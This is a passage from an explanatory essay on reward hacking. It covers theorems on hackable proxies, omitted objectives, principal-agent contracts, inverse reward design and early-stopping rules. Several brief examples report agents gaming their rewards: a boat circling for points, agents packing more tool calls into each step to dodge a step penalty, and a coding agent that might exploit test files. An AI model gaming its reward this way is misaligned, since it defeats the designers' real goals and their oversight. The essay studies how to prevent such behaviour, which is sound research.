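That paper also extends the idea to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, as the MuZero video controller did. An error in the model can reverse the ranking of two policies even if the reward is right. This is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the guarantee for finite lists doesn't carry over. But the paper derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a looser version of the problem.

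### Hackable doesn't mean harmful

The invented repair agent shows that a hackable pair may matter little. Suppose each unit of resources costs the designers 0.02, but the reward function charges 0.03. Investigating every task is the best policy at either rate, so the error does not harm a fully trained agent. The pair is still hackable, because the proxy misranks two other policies. Investigating 70% of tasks and giving up on the rest is worth 0.42 to the designers and earns a proxy reward of 0.315, while always guessing is worth 0.40 and earns 0.35. Training could in principle move the agent from the first policy to the second, and the designers would lose 0.02 per task until the agent learned a better policy.

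The theorem doesn't show how likely or how large a harmful change is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable doesn't tell you whether the resulting policy is beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work could ignore small reversals, or weight each one by how likely training is to encounter it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the definition based on a reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in the traffic and glucose simulators, is less strict.

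The theorem may not apply to large neural networks. It requires a set of policies that allows small changes in every direction, but a network with far fewer weights than its task has situations can represent only a small part of the possible policies. Skalse and colleagues leave the question mostly open for such restricted sets, giving one example that allows a safe, non-trivial proxy and another that doesn't. Even if the theorem doesn't apply, that is hardly reassuring, because networks did lower the true reward in Pan and colleagues' simulator experiments.

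They advise limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or using methods that don't maximise a reward. They also recommend treating a learned reward as a means of producing a policy in a safe setting, then testing the policy itself before deploying it.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more about the world. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means worsening another. The written objective includes only some of these attributes, and the agent pursues that objective as far as it can.

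Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. They reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and shifts resources evenly towards the other two:

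| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, each unit of diversity given up frees enough resources to add seven units of revenue. By the midpoint, the exchange is one for one, and a designer who checked the results then would see only improvement. After that, each gain in revenue is smaller than the loss of diversity it requires, and by the end the designers are worse off than before the system began.

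The loss in this version is small because I don't let the attributes fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, the true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns or takes ever more resources to improve. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

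A penalty on resource use can have the same problem because it covers only some resources. For example, Lamb and colleagues' agents used fewer steps by making more tool calls in each one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, and a combination of them:

- **Limit side effects.** If the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitably written proxy is a real gain. But the agent then has to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown list of things.
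- **Keep updating the objective.** At regular intervals, the person rewards the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until the midpoint, where the person should switch the system off or change the objective.
- **Do both.** The person repeatedly asks the agent to trade between the most and least valuable attributes while it holds the rest still. In theory this reaches the best possible state.

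Updating works only if the agent is efficient, meaning it never damages an omitted attribute without gaining something for the proxy. Otherwise a tiny gain in revenue could come with a huge loss of diversity, and the only safe instruction is to switch off at once. The agent must also change the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in.

Trained agents break several of these assumptions. They are often wasteful, like the boat that crashed and caught fire while it collected points. Training also usually stops well short of the maximum, so the worst outcomes in the theorem may never occur. The person in the model knows what the objective leaves out and what it is currently worth, which designers tend to miss.

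*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, since neither can cover every situation. The parties to a contract often plan to renegotiate, or expect a third party such as a court to fill the gaps. The paper argues that AI researchers should likewise assume that rewards will be imperfect and look for the best way to design them.

### Paying for the part you can measure

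Economists had studied a version of this problem three decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

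In the model, the worker divides effort between the tasks. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

pay = value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × effort displaced)

Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth 1, an hour of creative teaching is worth 1.5, and each extra hour of preparation displaces 0.4 hours of creative teaching. The best rate is then 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If preparation displaces 0.8 hours, the best rate is −0.2, so the school should discourage preparation even though it is useful. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, extra preparation increases creative teaching, so the displacement is negative and the best rate is above 1.

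In the extreme case, nobody can measure a home contractor's attention to detail, but the job is worthless without it. The contractor will do some work for a fixed wage and doesn't care how the effort is divided between detail and speed. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all the effort into speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

This gives designers a reason to reward a measurable result at less than its apparent value. Dariani and colleagues' Llama-based chemistry agent may be an example. Training it on its choice of tools improved that choice slightly but made its answers worse.

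A reward function can't copy a fixed wage, because people on a fixed wage still do some work, whereas an agent that always gets the same reward learns nothing from it. A pretrained language model is closer to a person on a fixed wage, because it already does many tasks reasonably well. For such a model, the nearest equivalent of a fixed wage would be less training on the part of the task that the reward measures.

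Agents don't get tired, so their tasks need not compete for effort, but a penalty on resource use can make them compete. With unlimited tokens, an agent could write a program and also check it for problems that the tests miss. If each token lowers the reward, the agent has a clear reason to skip the checking, which earns no reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that when performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the desired one. This is easier to apply to AI agents than their other suggestion. For example, a designer might block a coding agent's access to the test files.

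### Paying for exploration

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked what kind of pay encourages someone to try an unproven method. In each of the model's two periods, the agent can shirk, use a familiar method with a known success rate, or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would raise its expected success rate above that of the familiar method.

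Suppose a familiar method works half the time, while a new one has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. Using the familiar method twice gives one success on average. Trying the new method first, and going back to the familiar one if it fails, gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 successes on average, so exploring is worthwhile.

The employer sees the results but not the method, so what matters is how likely each result is under each plan:

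| Result | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first period | 50% | 40% |
| Failure in the first period | 50% | 60% |
| Success in both periods | 25% | 40% |

A bonus for early success therefore favours the familiar method, while a bonus for two successes favours the new one. Two successes are 1.6 times as likely when the agent explores, and an early failure is only 1.2 times as likely, so here the employer does better to pay for two successes than for an early failure. With a riskier method, early failure can be the stronger sign of exploration, and the best contract may then pay for it, with enough delayed pay to deter shirking. Under the best contract for exploration, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The employer also has to commit to both periods in advance, because a series of one-period contracts costs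 more and sometimes can't encourage exploration at all.

Manso's agent knows these odds and plans ahead, so the result is about exploration within a task. A learner still in training has to find out the odds by trial. Employers also have to pay wages in money and can't make them negative, while reward designers can give positive or negative points for free. Designers can usually record what the agent did and check directly whether it ran a test before changing a program.

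Tolerating early failure still seems useful. One simple way to do this is to penalize resource use only in successful attempts, as *FrogNano* does, so that an unsuccessful investigation earns the agent no less reward than giving up.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remedies so far need a person to notice what the reward leaves out. Inverse reward design, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the agent a reason to doubt the written reward without a person prompting it. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so she doesn't think to penalise lava. On a later map, the shortest route crosses lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives into it.

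The method assumes that Alice is fairly good at writing rewards for the maps she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

where β sets how competent the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. On maps without lava, a reward function that penalises lava heavily produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. What Alice wrote is therefore no evidence about lava either way, and the robot plans for the worst of the plausible cases.

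Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes eight steps. Under the reward as written, the direct route scores 6 and the detour scores 2. If the robot instead treats the lava's value as unknown, between −20 and 20, the direct route scores −14 in the worst case and the detour still scores 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. All methods did worse when the robot first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes mistakes lava for a target. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting readings on lava. The literal robot relied on the sensor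 that its reward happened to use, while the cautious robot went to a target where both sensors' readings matched.

No theorem guarantees that the true reward will be high, and caution can make the robot miss good outcomes. It would avoid the unfamiliar square even if the square were a pot of gold, because the calculation would be the same. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding 100 to every score under one candidate reward can change which candidate is the worst without changing which route scores highest under that candidate. Comparing each route with the robot's behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

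The method also can't correct an exploit that was present during training. The lagoon in CoastRunners was part of the game OpenAI used for training. An agent that assumed its designers had chosen the score well for that game would take the circling as evidence that they wanted it to circle.

The method is also hard to scale, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each of many candidate rewards. The candidates must include something close to the true reward, and the tests covered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps that restriction, though a learning algorithm may supply the features. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* applies similar caution during training by weakening updates where the written reward is likely to be far off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the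 most useful next step to be having the robot ask the designer about what it is unsure of.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A designer can also keep the reward unchanged and train on it less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop training, again treating policies as points and rewards as directions. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Training starts at a point inside this shape and moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too.

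When training reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lead away from the true objective. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows with more training.

Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The rule is to stop when

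proxy gain ÷ change in visit counts < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

To see why, take a proxy of size 1 and a step at an angle φ from it. The step raises the proxy reward by cos φ per unit of change. The true reward could lie up to θ from the proxy, so its angle from the step could be as large as φ + θ. If that angle exceeds 90°, the step lowers the true reward. This is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. With θ = 30°, training can continue as long as each unit of change raises the proxy reward by at least 0.5. A step at 70° raises it by only 0.34, and the true reward could be at 100° from the step, so training should stop before taking it.

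If the bound on the angle is right, the true reward can't fall before the stopping point. And if the proxy's gains shrink steadily during training, no other point on the path has a better worst case.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, with random rewards and proxies at various distances from them. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This is weak evidence of how often rewards written by people fail, because nobody designed these proxies for a purpose. With the rule, the fall never happened. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training before any possible true reward within the angle could fall, when most of them would still have been rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward. Karwowski and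 colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

The rule depends on the designer's estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. The rule also requires visit counts, which in any large environment a designer would have to estimate from sample runs. These estimates are noisy and take a lot of resources to produce. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. A designer with enough of these judgements could also use them to check the policy directly from time to time, and stop training when they get worse.

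They also derive a training objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, instead of just those on one path. The robust method that Liu and colleagues later tried in the traffic and glucose simulators is similar, but it assumes a correlation under a reference policy instead of an angle. The correlation may be easier to estimate because it depends only on situations that the reference policy visits.

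Karwowski and colleagues would like to see algorithms that refine the reward during training. The stopping rule could then mark when the agent needs more information about the true objective, and training could continue once the agent has that information.
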